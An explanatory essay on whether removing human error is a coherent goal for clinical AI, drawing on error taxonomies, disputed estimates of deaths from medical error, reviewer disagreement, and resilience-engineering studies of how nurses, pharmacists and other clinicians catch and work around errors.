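# Is removing human error a coherent goal for clinical AI?

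## What would it mean to remove human error from medicine?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to do parts of patient care, such as reading scans, suggesting diagnoses, drafting treatment plans and, in a few places, prescribing drugs. Companies, doctors and public bodies that promote it often say it could remove human error from medicine. Human error here means an action or judgement by a person that falls short of an intention or an accepted standard, whether or not harm follows.

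The main objection comes from resilience engineering, the study of how systems keep working under varying and unexpected conditions. Clinicians make errors, but they also prevent harm by adjusting their work to each patient and to whatever has gone wrong that day. A health service that tries to remove the errors may also remove this protection. Judging this objection requires knowing what "removing human error" would involve, and people who use the phrase want quite different things.

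### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Most of the vocabulary comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in hazardous industries. Reason defined an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. The definition reached a wide medical readership through *To Err Is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine report that made medical error a public issue in the United States.

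This scheme is based on intention. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution* (2008), Reason first asks whether the person meant to act, since an involuntary movement is not an error. If they did, he asks whether the action went as planned, and then whether the plan was good enough to reach its goal.

An action that departs from the plan is a slip or a lapse. A slip is visible in what the person does, as when a physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams of a drug writes 5. A lapse is a failure of memory. Bonella, Alves and colleagues (2023) interviewed 34 junior doctors for *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*. One had forgotten to stop a patient's clot-preventing drug before an operation, so the team had to cancel the surgery.

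In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong. Sometimes they apply a familiar rule to a case it doesn't fit. One of the Brazilian doctors, rushing through a long list of patients, prescribed the same two painkillers to every pregnant woman out of habit, including a woman allergic to one of them. Sometimes they lack the necessary knowledge, like the colleague who gave a pregnant patient an antifungal drug with a known risk in pregnancy.

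A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. The Brazilian hospital's computer let doctors copy the previous day's prescription, but it deleted the old one at 11 am. To meet that deadline, doctors copied and released prescriptions before examining the patient, and several errors followed. Violations were the second most common type, after slips, among the 105 errors the doctors described, although what people recall in interviews is weak evidence of true rates. The doctors saw these acts as trouble getting the work done on time, not as violations.

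Reason separates violations from errors because people intend them, and groups the two together as "unsafe acts". The broader definition of human error used above includes violations, since they fall short of an accepted standard. A machine that catches a slip helps the doctor do what they intended, but one that blocks a violation overrules a decision that may have had a reason behind it. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, sorted 31 violations by motive. Fourteen were routine shortcuts, such as not measuring the water for a liquid antibiotic accurately. Eight were "situational", meaning that organisational failings such as a high workload provoked them, and staff typically saw these as essential to getting the job done.

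### Errors without harm, and harm without error

An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by medical care rather than by the underlying disease. It can happen with or without an error. Suppose a patient with no history of allergies takes an antibiotic and has an allergic reaction. The Institute of Medicine counts this as an adverse event without an error, because nobody had reason to expect the reaction. If the patient's record had listed the allergy and the doctor hadn't looked, the Institute would call the same reaction a "preventable adverse event", because an error led to it.

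Errors without harm are far more common. For example, the pregnant woman with the allergy was wrongly prescribed a drug that, by the doctor's account, she almost received. Reason judges that the vast majority of errors have no consequences and that many go unnoticed.

Two large reviews of hospital records, one covering New York in 1984 and the other Colorado and Utah in 1992, give a rough idea of how much medical error and patient harm overlap. Reviewers found adverse events in 3.7% and 2.9% of hospital stays, and they attributed 58% and 53% of those events to error. If those judgments were right, eliminating every error would still have left more than two-fifths of the adverse events. A hospital could also eliminate thousands of harmless errors without preventing any injuries.

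Reason (2000), in *Human error*, used a now-famous image in patient safety to explain why so few errors do damage. He compared a hazardous system's several layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually comes only when holes in many slices line up. Some holes are "active failures", the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient. Others come from "latent conditions", which result from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures and can lie dormant for years.

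One of the Institute of Medicine's cases shows both kinds of hole. A nurse new to the team set up three drug pumps for a heart procedure, one of them a slightly unfamiliar model. The anaesthetist usually checked the pumps, but was late from another operation and only glanced at them. During surgery one pump let its drug run freely into the patient, who received an overdose but recovered. The typical response, retraining the nurse, would have left the pump's design, the crowded schedule and the lack of a shared checklist unchanged.

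In Reason's Swiss cheese model, people commit the active failures, but surgeons, anaesthetists and other staff are also among the layers of defence. An AI system could add another layer or replace a person who serves as one, and these two changes may affect safety differently.

### How AI inherited the target

The Institute of Medicine released *To Err Is Human* on 29 November 1999, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *An Overview of To Err is Human* (2008). The report's committee extrapolated from the two record reviews to estimate that medical error caused between 44,000 and 98,000 deaths a year in American hospitals, a range that researchers have disputed ever since. The committee defined safety as freedom from accidental injury, but its target was to cut errors by at least 50% within five years, and errors and injuries don't always coincide, as just described.

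The committee proposed designing the system so that errors became rarer and did less damage, without getting rid of people. Its best example was anaesthesia. By the figures it collected, deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from two per 10,000 in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000. The figures come from different studies in different countries, so the size of the fall is approximate. The committee credited the fall to better monitoring, practice guidelines and other systematic changes, none of which replaced the anaesthetist.

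By the time it published *Patient Safety* (2004), the Institute of Medicine had concluded that information technology must be a core part of any full strategy for safer care. AI has since taken on that role. At a conference in December 2024, health executives said AI would simplify processes and free up doctors' time, with the hope of reducing human error (Fortune, 2024).

The most ambitious official statement comes from the same institute, renamed the National Academy of Medicine in 2015. In *Patient Safety in the Era of AI*, a 2026 commentary for the academy, Austad, Fontaine and colleagues begin with *To Err Is Human* and judge that the overall rate of patient harm has been hard to change. They argue that AI can enable "care that is inherently safe". They want health care to move away from a system "primarily dependent on human intervention" and towards one with "an agentic AI safety infrastructure",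 where "agentic" describes AI that can carry out a series of steps by itself. Those phrases alone suggest a plan to remove clinicians from care, but the commentary also lists the health workforce among the resources that safety needs and treats people as able to adapt.

### What the AI would do

How any of this would work depends on the job that the AI has, and the jobs differ a good deal.

AI can check for something missed or wrong while the clinician works as before. Hospital computers have long done simple versions of this, such as the alert in the Brazilian prescribing system when the dose of certain drugs exceeds a maximum. Newer software analyses the video during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and marks possible growths. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, reports that across forty randomised trials this raised the detection of polyps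 and adenomas, which are precancerous growths, by more than 20%.

AI can also advise, by proposing a diagnosis or treatment for the clinician to accept or reject. Topol cites a randomised trial in 15 Nairobi clinics, with nearly 40,000 patient visits, in which an AI consult tool reduced clinicians' errors in diagnosis and treatment. Checking and advising overlap, and the AAMC's *AI joins the OR staff with an assignment* describes surgeons trying out both in the operating theatre.

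A third possibility is for clinicians and software to share the task. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and software can do part of that reading. In the largest randomised trial of medical AI that Topol describes, with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found about 30% more cancers than radiologists without it. This result measures detection, not how much longer or better the women lived.

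When an AI checks or advises, a clinician is normally in the loop, meaning that they must review or approve its output before it affects care. When an AI shares a task with clinicians, this may no longer be true. In reading scans, for example, it depends on whether a radiologist still looks at every scan.

Finally, clinical AI can be autonomous, meaning that its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. In January 2026 Fortune reported that Utah was letting AI prescribe some drugs, despite physicians' warnings about the risk to patients. Such arrangements are still unusual, partly for reasons unrelated to how good the software is. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, points out that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and that the rules on regulation and liability assume a human is supervising.

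### Three versions of the goal

The most modest version of the goal is to reduce harmful errors in a specific task, such as missed cancers in mammography or tenfold overdoses. The 50% target and the executives' hopes in 2024 were in this spirit. This version is also the easiest to test. Researchers can compare the task with and without the AI, provided they measure harm as well as errors and look for new errors the AI introduces.

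Taken literally, though, removing human error means leaving none. Few people promise this outright, but some official language comes close. The World Health Organization's current safety plan is subtitled "Towards eliminating avoidable harm in health care", which is a goal about harm that readers can easily mistake for a goal about error. The literal goal would also have to cover errors by people who never meet the patient, such as the designers, managers and procedure writers whose decisions create latent conditions.

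"Errors cannot be eradicated", Reason wrote, though people can anticipate and manage them. Reason argued that errors come from the same abilities nobody would want to lose. Skilled habit lets a nurse work quickly but also produces slips. People who can concentrate on one plan will miss things outside it, and people facing a new situation learn partly by getting it wrong. Resilience engineers build on a similar idea when they contrast Safety-I, which looks for causes of failure to remove, with Safety-II, which studies how ordinary work succeeds. *Resilient Healthcare and the Safety-I and Safety-II Frameworks* (Deutsch, Van and Mossburg, 2022) treats the two views as complementary. If Reason is right that these abilities also produce errors, removing human error entirely might be possible only by replacing the people.

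Some people now propose making care safer by removing the human who errs. Elon Musk, who expects Tesla's robots to outnumber surgeons within a few years, put the case briefly on a podcast in January 2026: "Doctors have limited time. They make mistakes" (reported in Fortune, 2026).

Emanuel and colleagues (2026) make a much more careful case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA. They limit it to five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to do better at these tasks than a doctor, and better than a doctor working with AI, because the doctor will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. Two of the authors have a commercial stake in the answer. Neal Khosla runs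 Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics.

An autonomous system could meet this version of the goal while making errors of its own, as long as it did less harm in total than the clinicians it replaced. Emanuel and co-author Abe Baker-Butler make a similar argument in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They compare a doctor in the loop to a human driver in a car with automatic safety features, and claim that such cars kill 70% more people than driverless Waymo taxis would. They write, "Keeping the physician in the loop will produce more harm than good." Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* the JAMA article set out to rebut, concedes that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts. But he disputes what they infer from this, because he thinks doctors do a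 good deal for patients besides diagnosing them and choosing their treatment.

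## Can errors be identified and counted well enough to be removed?

All three versions of the goal assume that people can recognise errors and agree on what counts as one. Some of the researchers who founded resilience engineering doubt this. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, wrote that human error "is not a well defined category of human performance". In their view, attributing an accident to someone's error is a social and psychological process, not an objective measurement. If that's right, a hospital has no objective way to identify the errors it is supposed to remove.

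### How an act comes to be called an error

People usually look for errors after something has gone wrong. According to Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, the search tends to stop at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. The investigators already know how the case ended, so they can tell which of the day's many small decisions mattered. Woods and Cook think people at work mostly act reasonably given what they know, where their attention is and which goals they are trying to balance. An investigator who calls a clinician's decision an error is judging it with information the clinician lacked.

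Investigators also need a standard for judging what counts as an error, and they have some choice about which one to use. Woods and Cook give an example from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne took his own observations as correct and fired an assistant whose observations didn't match them. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found that observers generally differed widely, because the method combined listening to a clock with watching through a telescope.

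Medical reviewers also have to choose between definitions of error. The National Academy of Medicine defines a diagnostic error as a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to communicate it to the patient. The World Health Organization uses the same definition, according to *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors*. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of records from 21 English general practices, uses a narrower one, counting only missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis on the evidence available. Suppose a woman's stroke begins with only dizziness, and a doctor examines her properly and sends her home undiagnosed. This is a diagnostic error under the Academy's definition, but under the English one it depends on whether anything at the time pointed to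 a stroke. *Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, 2016) lists an even looser definition, which includes any act that "does not achieve its intended outcome". Without Reason's exception for chance, every sensible treatment that failed would count as an error.

The critics also argue that an act counted as an error in one case often works in others. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue that staff constantly adapt what they do to the conditions, and that this produces both the many good results and the few bad ones. They reject the idea that clinical work has two modes, correct and faulty. For example, a nurse might read an ambiguous order and work out from experience what the doctor meant. Nobody records this unless the nurse is wrong, in which case a reviewer writes "failed to clarify order".

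Hollnagel and colleagues add that lists of error types often mix up error as a result, such as a patient getting the wrong drug, with error as the cause of that result. Sidney Dekker, another critic of the concept, argues in *The Field Guide* that if harm comes only when several failures line up, as in Reason's Swiss cheese model, picking out one person's act as the root cause is a choice.

This is a serious objection to removing errors by listing the acts that preceded harm and forbidding them. A rule against interpreting unclear orders would also stop the interpretations that got patients their drugs on time. The objection is much weaker against the idea that errors exist. An act can be a bad decision even when it turns out well, and a reviewer can in principle recognize this without knowing the outcome. Researchers can test whether reviewers do so in practice.

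### What knowing the outcome does to reviewers

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case the researchers wrote a twin that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They split the originals and twins at random into two sets. The anaesthetists didn't know the study's purpose.

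The proportion of ratings of "appropriate" care fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to see an outcome as more likely than it looked beforehand. Woods and Cook describe experiments, starting with Baruch Fischhoff's in 1975, in which people who knew how events had ended overestimated what they would have foreseen. They did so even when warned about the bias, and they also misremembered what they themselves had known.

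Caplan and colleagues let reviewers rely on their own sense of prudent practice, and written criteria might have reduced the bias they found. But hospital reviews normally start from a bad outcome, so that bias matters for most real counts of error.

In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports and agreed on whether human error was present more often than chance would explain. This counts against the view that error is purely subjective, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since people who all know about the same disaster may share the same bias.

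### Why the totals differ so much

The case for removing human error often starts from a national estimate of the harm it causes. The Institute of Medicine's range is the most famous, and Makary and Daniel published a much higher estimate. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) gives a much lower one. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) gives the largest, but it counts disabilities as well as deaths.

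| Source | US total per year | What the total covers | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine | 44,000–98,000 | Hospital deaths from preventable adverse events | Two reviews of hospital admissions |
| Makary and Daniel | 251,454 | Hospital deaths from medical error | Average of four earlier estimates |
| Rodwin and colleagues | 22,165 | Preventable hospital deaths | Eight reviews of hospital deaths |
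| Newman-Toker and colleagues | 795,000 | 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities after a missed or late diagnosis, in any setting | New cases of disease, multiplied by published error and harm rates |

For its upper estimate, the Institute of Medicine's committee applied New York's rates of adverse events and of error, given earlier, to the 33.6 million American hospital admissions in 1997. In New York, 13.6% of adverse events ended in death, which gives about 98,000 deaths. The lower estimate, based on Colorado and Utah, is less than half that, mainly because only 6.6% of adverse events there ended in death.

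Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) object in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* that studies like these had no method for deciding whether an adverse event caused the death that followed. They imagine a patient with severe sepsis who gets a rash from an antibiotic despite a known allergy. The rash is a preventable adverse event. But if the patient's organs keep failing and he dies a week after doctors change the drug, the error probably didn't kill him. The committee's figures could also be too low, since the reviewers could find only documented errors.

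Makary and Daniel's figure of 251,454 deserves very little weight. They collected no new data and took the plain average of four estimates, as Shojania and Dixon-Woods explain. Three came from record reviews that found 9, 12 and 14 deaths. The fourth came from HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings, and put preventable deaths at 389,576 a year, more than half of all deaths in American hospitals. One of the reviews covered only patients on Medicare, the insurance programme mainly for people over 65, yet the extrapolation applied their risk to every hospital stay, including births.

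Rodwin and colleagues pooled eight studies in which doctors reviewed 12,503 hospital deaths and judged whether each was more than 50% likely to have been preventable. The pooled rate was 3.1%. This method is better at excluding patients who died with an error but not because of it. However, none of the studies took place in the United States, and the 50% cut-off misses some avoidable deaths. If better care would have given each of 100 patients a one-in-three chance of survival, about 33 of them died avoidably, but this method would count none of those deaths.

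For each of 15 dangerous conditions, such as stroke, sepsis and lung cancer, Newman-Toker and colleagues multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, then by the share of those patients who die or become permanently disabled. Adding other cancers, infections and vascular events brought the total to 603,000 patients. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis to these three categories, so the team scaled the total up to 795,000.

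The estimate depends heavily on the second multiplication. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, traced the average harm rate, 30.8% per diagnostic error, to 374 harms in five studies. Two of the five were surveys in which doctors recalled an error, and doctors probably recall the worst ones. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues prefer the lower figure of 549,000, which Newman-Toker and colleagues got by counting only each patient's principal diagnosis for infections and vascular events.

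Most of this harm starts or happens outside the scope of the other three estimates, but that explains only part of the gap. Newman-Toker and colleagues put deaths from misdiagnosis inside hospitals at about 105,000, nearly five times Rodwin's total for errors of every kind. They also say it is uncertain how many of the deaths in their estimate were preventable. But Shojania and Dixon-Woods concede that chart reviewers have trouble spotting missed diagnoses, because most American hospitals do few autopsies.

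Among estimates of hospital deaths that better care would probably have prevented, those around 20,000 to 25,000 have the most direct evidence. The toll of missed diagnoses across all of medicine is probably much larger, but much less certain.

Counts of errors are even less certain than counts of deaths. Newman-Toker and colleagues think Americans experience tens of millions of diagnostic errors a year, but that the total depends heavily on the threshold for calling something an error. With cancer, researchers who count shorter delays as errors get higher rates. Some people writing about AI don't mention this. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* applies an error rate of 5% to 20%, taken from autopsies and expert opinion, to 1.3 billion health care visits and reports "65 to 260 million diagnostic errors each year". But the error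 rate among patients who reach autopsy is a poor guide to the rate among people who come in for a routine check.

### How far reviewers agree on single cases

In 2001 Hayward and Hofer tested the judgement behind most of these totals by having doctors review the records of 111 patients who died at seven American veterans' hospitals. Up to 14 doctors reviewed a single death. They rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with optimal care, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But when one reviewer blamed an error, most of the others usually disagreed, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*.

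Rodwin and colleagues list the study's intraclass correlation as 0.34, which means that about a third of the variation in ratings came from real differences between cases. The rest came from differences between reviewers and from chance. Agreement was somewhat better in later studies. Three of the large ones that Rodwin and colleagues pooled reported kappa scores of 0.40 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

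A reply in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), pointed out that 6% was remarkably close to the 8% in the earlier New York study. If reviewers disagree at random, their harsh and lenient ratings roughly cancel out over many cases, so the average can be fairly stable even when the verdict on any one patient is close to a guess. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the reviewers share, such as outcome bias. Hayward said the results still supported the view "that there is a big problem" (quoted in *Patient Safety Alert*).

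This matters when someone acts on the single verdict. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) criticised a British government plan to rank hospitals using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. One of its two objections was that reviewers can't reliably say whether a particular death was avoidable.

### Errors that nobody disputes

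These criticisms don't cast doubt on the plainest cases. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee has made an error by any standard, and so has a doctor who accidentally prescribes ten times the intended dose. The dosing error is especially hard for critics to dispute because it is judged against the doctor's own intention rather than a reviewer's opinion. A pharmacist can also catch it before the patient takes anything, so identifying it doesn't depend on the outcome.

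The critics' own evidence depends on errors like these. Woods and Cook praise a 1947 study of military pilots by Fitts and Jones, which showed that poorly designed instruments and controls led pilots to misread dials and operate the wrong control. Fitts and Jones could show this only because they could recognise a misreading, including the many that pilots corrected before they caused harm. Woods and Cook reject stopping there and blaming the pilot. They even say that researchers are often good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make, though not when or how many.

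A concept can be useful even if its boundaries are unclear. Doctors disagree about exactly where high blood pressure begins, and they still treat it. But unclear boundaries do rule out a target of zero errors, because a hospital could reach zero by changing what it counts as an error.

The modest version of the goal makes sense for wrong doses, wrong sites and known allergies. But far fewer cases are this clear in diagnosis, where Newman-Toker and colleagues think medical error does the most damage. Reviewers of a diagnosis have to decide how soon the doctor should have suspected the disease, on what evidence, and how many healthy people it would have been worth testing to find it.

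### What AI learns from reviewers' labels

Suppose a company wants software that spots diagnostic errors in patients' records. It pays doctors to label old cases "error" or "no error" and trains a model to predict the labels. The model learns what these doctors tend to call an error. If the doctors knew how the patients fared, as in the experiment by Caplan and colleagues, the "error" labels will cluster among patients who did badly. The software may then learn to recognise very sick patients and flag them whether or not their care was poor. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists the general problem of labels that poorly match what the developer wants to detect among AI's characteristic errors.

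Disagreement between reviewers also makes the software harder to test. If each label comes from one doctor, even a perfect system will often contradict it, and the developer can't tell which is wrong. Averaging the judgments of several reviewers helps. If one reviewer has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If Hayward and Hofer's 0.34 applies to a single reviewer, reaching 0.8 would take about eight reviewers per case. That is expensive, and averaging doesn't remove any bias the reviewers share.

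Trials are less exposed to these problems than national totals are. If the same reviewers judge care with and without AI, and don't know which is which, their strictness affects both groups alike, so the comparison can be sound even if the absolute number of errors is unreliable. It can still mislead if the AI changes what clinicians write in the notes more than what they do for the patient. A fall in rated errors, like the one in the Nairobi clinics, is not in itself evidence that patients got better.

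Developers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the label carefully. Software that checks doses can compare each order with a written limit, without a reviewer. For diagnosis, developers can show reviewers only what the clinician could have known at the time, not the outcome, and record split votes instead of forcing a verdict.

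## How much everyday safety comes from clinicians' adjustments?

Error counts record the harm that clinicians do. The objection from resilience engineering is that clinicians also prevent harm, which hospitals rarely count. Suppose a nurse makes ten mistakes a year and catches fifty made by other people. A hospital that looked only at the ten mistakes would badly underestimate what it would lose by replacing the nurse.

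Resilience engineers think much of everyday safety comes from clinicians adjusting the planned way of working to suit the patient or the conditions.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

The best-known statement of the theory for health care is the 2015 white paper by Hollnagel and colleagues, which defines Safety-I as the view that a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Managers who hold this view investigate failures to find the causes, then remove the causes or put up barriers. They tend to see people as a hazard because people are the most variable part of the system.

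Safety-II is the view that a system is safe when it can succeed under varying conditions. Managers who hold this view study how ordinary work succeeds, and they see people as the source of the flexibility that success requires.

Hollnagel and colleagues put the failure rate among hospital patients at between a few percent and 10%, so care goes right at least nine times in ten. Regulators demand detailed reports on the failures, but hardly anyone investigates the successes. Hollnagel and colleagues think hospitals therefore know little about how they keep patients safe on a normal day.

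To explain the successes, they distinguish work-as-imagined (work as procedures and designers describe it) from work-as-done (work as people carry it out). They trace the faith in work-as-imagined to Frederick Taylor, who in the early twentieth century broke factory jobs into steps and looked for the best way to do each one. This suited production lines, but an emergency doctor who read and applied all fifty or more pages of a guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time to treat anyone.

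*The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) gives a more everyday example. Planners design an emergency department's workflow assuming it has enough capacity for the patients who arrive. Often it doesn't, so clinicians order tests early, switch between patients while they wait for results, and put people in spaces meant for something else.

The white paper's boldest claim is that success and failure have the same source. Staff seldom have all the time, equipment or information they need, so their adjustments are approximate. Ordering tests before a full examination, for example, gets most patients treated sooner but occasionally means someone has the wrong tests. Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that managers can't prevent failures by eliminating variability, because that would eliminate successes too.

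If that were true everywhere, removing human error would be self-defeating. But the paper says that most adverse events are still simple enough to handle in the familiar way, and it recommends that hospitals combine the two views. It also says that industries such as manufacturing should need little adjustment, because designers can specify the work closely and operators can stop when conditions turn bad. Hospitals usually can't stop. How much patients depend on adjustment is therefore a question about particular kinds of care, and evidence can help answer it.

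### What nurses and pharmacists catch

The most useful numbers on how often clinicians prevent harm come from a study of drug errors at two Boston teaching hospitals. Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, followed 11 wards and intensive care units for six months in 1993. A companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), reports 4,031 admissions.

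Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked staff about drug errors and read every patient's record. Interviewers then questioned everyone who knew about an incident, with doctors questioning doctors and nurses questioning nurses. The researchers kept only errors that injured a patient or could have. They found 334 and recorded the stage at which each occurred and whether anyone caught it in time.

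| Stage of the error | Errors | Caught in time | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Staff transcribe the order | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Nurses made 86% of the catches and pharmacists 12%. They were especially good at catching wrong doses, stopping 35 of the 50 that doctors ordered. Nurses also stopped ten orders for drugs the patient was known to be allergic to, though they gave such drugs to five other patients. When a nurse made an error, almost nobody was left to catch it.

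If nobody had checked the doctors' orders, 130 dangerous ones would have gone through instead of 67. The true share of errors caught could be higher than the table suggests. Leape and colleagues suspect that they missed many catches, because a nurse who queries a mistaken order by telephone leaves no record of it. The share could also be lower, because they must have missed some errors that nobody noticed.

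It's less clear how many of the catches were adjustments. The hospitals required nurses to check each drug against the patient's allergies, so a nurse who stopped a drug because of an allergy was following the plan and, in Safety-I terms, was a barrier that worked. A nurse who held back a correctly written dose of morphine because the patient seemed unusually drowsy would be much closer to what Hollnagel and colleagues mean by an adjustment. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of catch.

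More patients also escaped injury by luck than because somebody caught the error. Somebody caught 91 errors, another 156 went uncaught but happened to do no harm, and 87 caused an injury.

The researchers thought that computer systems, as well as people, could catch errors. They traced 78% of the errors to seven weaknesses in how the hospitals handled information. Allergy notes, for example, could be in several parts of a patient's chart. One hospital had just introduced a computer system that checked each order against the patient's recorded allergies. The hospitals were also bringing pharmacists onto the wards to join doctors' rounds, which added a person who might catch an error.

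### Adjustments that researchers have recorded

To study adjustments more directly, researchers mostly ask clinicians about them or watch clinicians work. For *When Things Go Right*, Boettcher, Aranda and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff at a Milwaukee emergency department that sees about 76,000 patients a year. Eighty-four people, mostly nurses and doctors, replied and gave 127 accounts of someone acting to keep a patient safe.

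In one of them, a doctor announced plans to put a needle into the left side of a patient's chest to release trapped air, but was preparing the right side. A physician assistant watching from the back of the room stopped the procedure. Another respondent checked what should have been a local anaesthetic and found that a nurse had fetched etomidate, a drug that makes people unconscious.

Staff also gave 42 accounts of bypassing a policy or the usual workflow, although four of these actually described following one. During a power cut, the team's drug cabinet wouldn't open when a patient with dangerously low blood sugar needed dextrose, so a nurse overrode a cabinet in another part of the department. Someone else let a patient go outside to smoke because the patient would otherwise have left before doctors could check for a stroke.

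These accounts show that adjustments happen and some matter a great deal. They can't show how often adjustments help, because the survey question was about times when someone had kept a patient safe, so people had no reason to mention improvisations that had gone badly. Many of the 127 actions, such as double-checking a drug, were also part of the job as planned. Of the 41 people who answered the rating questions, 30 said that policies matched their daily work most of the time or almost always. Work-as-imagined and work-as-done don't seem to have differed much, at least in that department.

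Other researchers use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps work as a set of linked activities to see how ordinary variation in one affects the others. Verhagen and colleagues describe a FRAM study of how hospitals manage blood-thinning drugs before surgery. An experienced secretary with no formal responsibility for the drugs used a personal checklist to spot treatment plans that departed from standard practice, then phoned the doctor to ask whether the departure was deliberate.

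A hospital that automated the secretary's official duties could lose this check without knowing it existed. But Verhagen and colleagues call the example anecdotal, and it doesn't show how many bad plans the secretary caught.

*What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* (Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024) applies FRAM to the care of patients who deteriorate after surgery and compares it with an older method, SHERPA. In SHERPA, an analyst breaks a task into steps and asks what error could occur at each one, such as leaving out a check or doing the right thing to the wrong object. The same researcher used both methods, and the paper presents the result as a reflection on experience, not an independent test.

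Researchers could measure rescue using rates of "failure to rescue", the surgical term for a patient's death after a major complication. Sujan and colleagues cite rates between 8% and 18% across surgical settings. If Safety-II is right, hospitals that respond to complications more flexibly should have lower rates than other hospitals with similar patients.

Research on resilience in health care describes how clinicians adjust far better than it measures how much harm this prevents. In *Resilient Health Care*, Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020) searched for studies of such resilience up to April 2019 and included 36. Twenty-nine used only qualitative methods, such as interviews and observation. The other seven also used numerical data, and one of them, from Israel, examined how staff handed over patients and how many errors followed on the next shift. More studies have appeared since then.

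### Workarounds to barcode scanners

Hospitals have since added a barcode check at the stage where Leape and colleagues found that almost nobody caught mistakes. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and a computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how people used these systems. They observed and interviewed staff, took part in a hospital's formal analysis of what could go wrong, and examined logs of scanner overrides. According to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, they documented 15 types of workaround (informal ways of getting past an obstacle in the normal workflow) and 31 causes.

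The causes included drugs and patients with no barcode, and packages where another label covered it. Scanning a wristband could also mean waking a patient just to give a drug through a drip. A nurse who skips the scan in such cases may be helping the patient, as the nurse who fetched the dextrose in Milwaukee did.

Other workarounds defeated the purpose of the system. Staff attached copies of patients' wristband barcodes to computer carts so they could scan them without going to the bedside. They also scanned several patients' drugs and then carried them all on one cart. The computer would then record a correct match even if the nurse gave the drug to the wrong patient.

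This fits the white paper's claim that success and failure have the same source, since in both cases nurses were adapting to a system that got in the way of their work. But a hospital can stop people printing spare wristband codes and still let nurses give an urgent drug without a scan. Koppel and colleagues blamed most workarounds on poorly designed processes, and recommended making the official process easier than the workaround. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, similarly found that a poor fit between scanners and clinical work can easily undermine the scanners' benefits.

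Workarounds can also distort the evidence about safety. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a research review, includes a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as one. A manager on those wards could have seen reported errors fall while patients were no safer.

### When fewer errors mean more failures

Replacing a clinician with a machine changes both how many errors are made and how many are caught. The following invented example shows how a machine can make far fewer errors than clinicians and still leave patients worse off.

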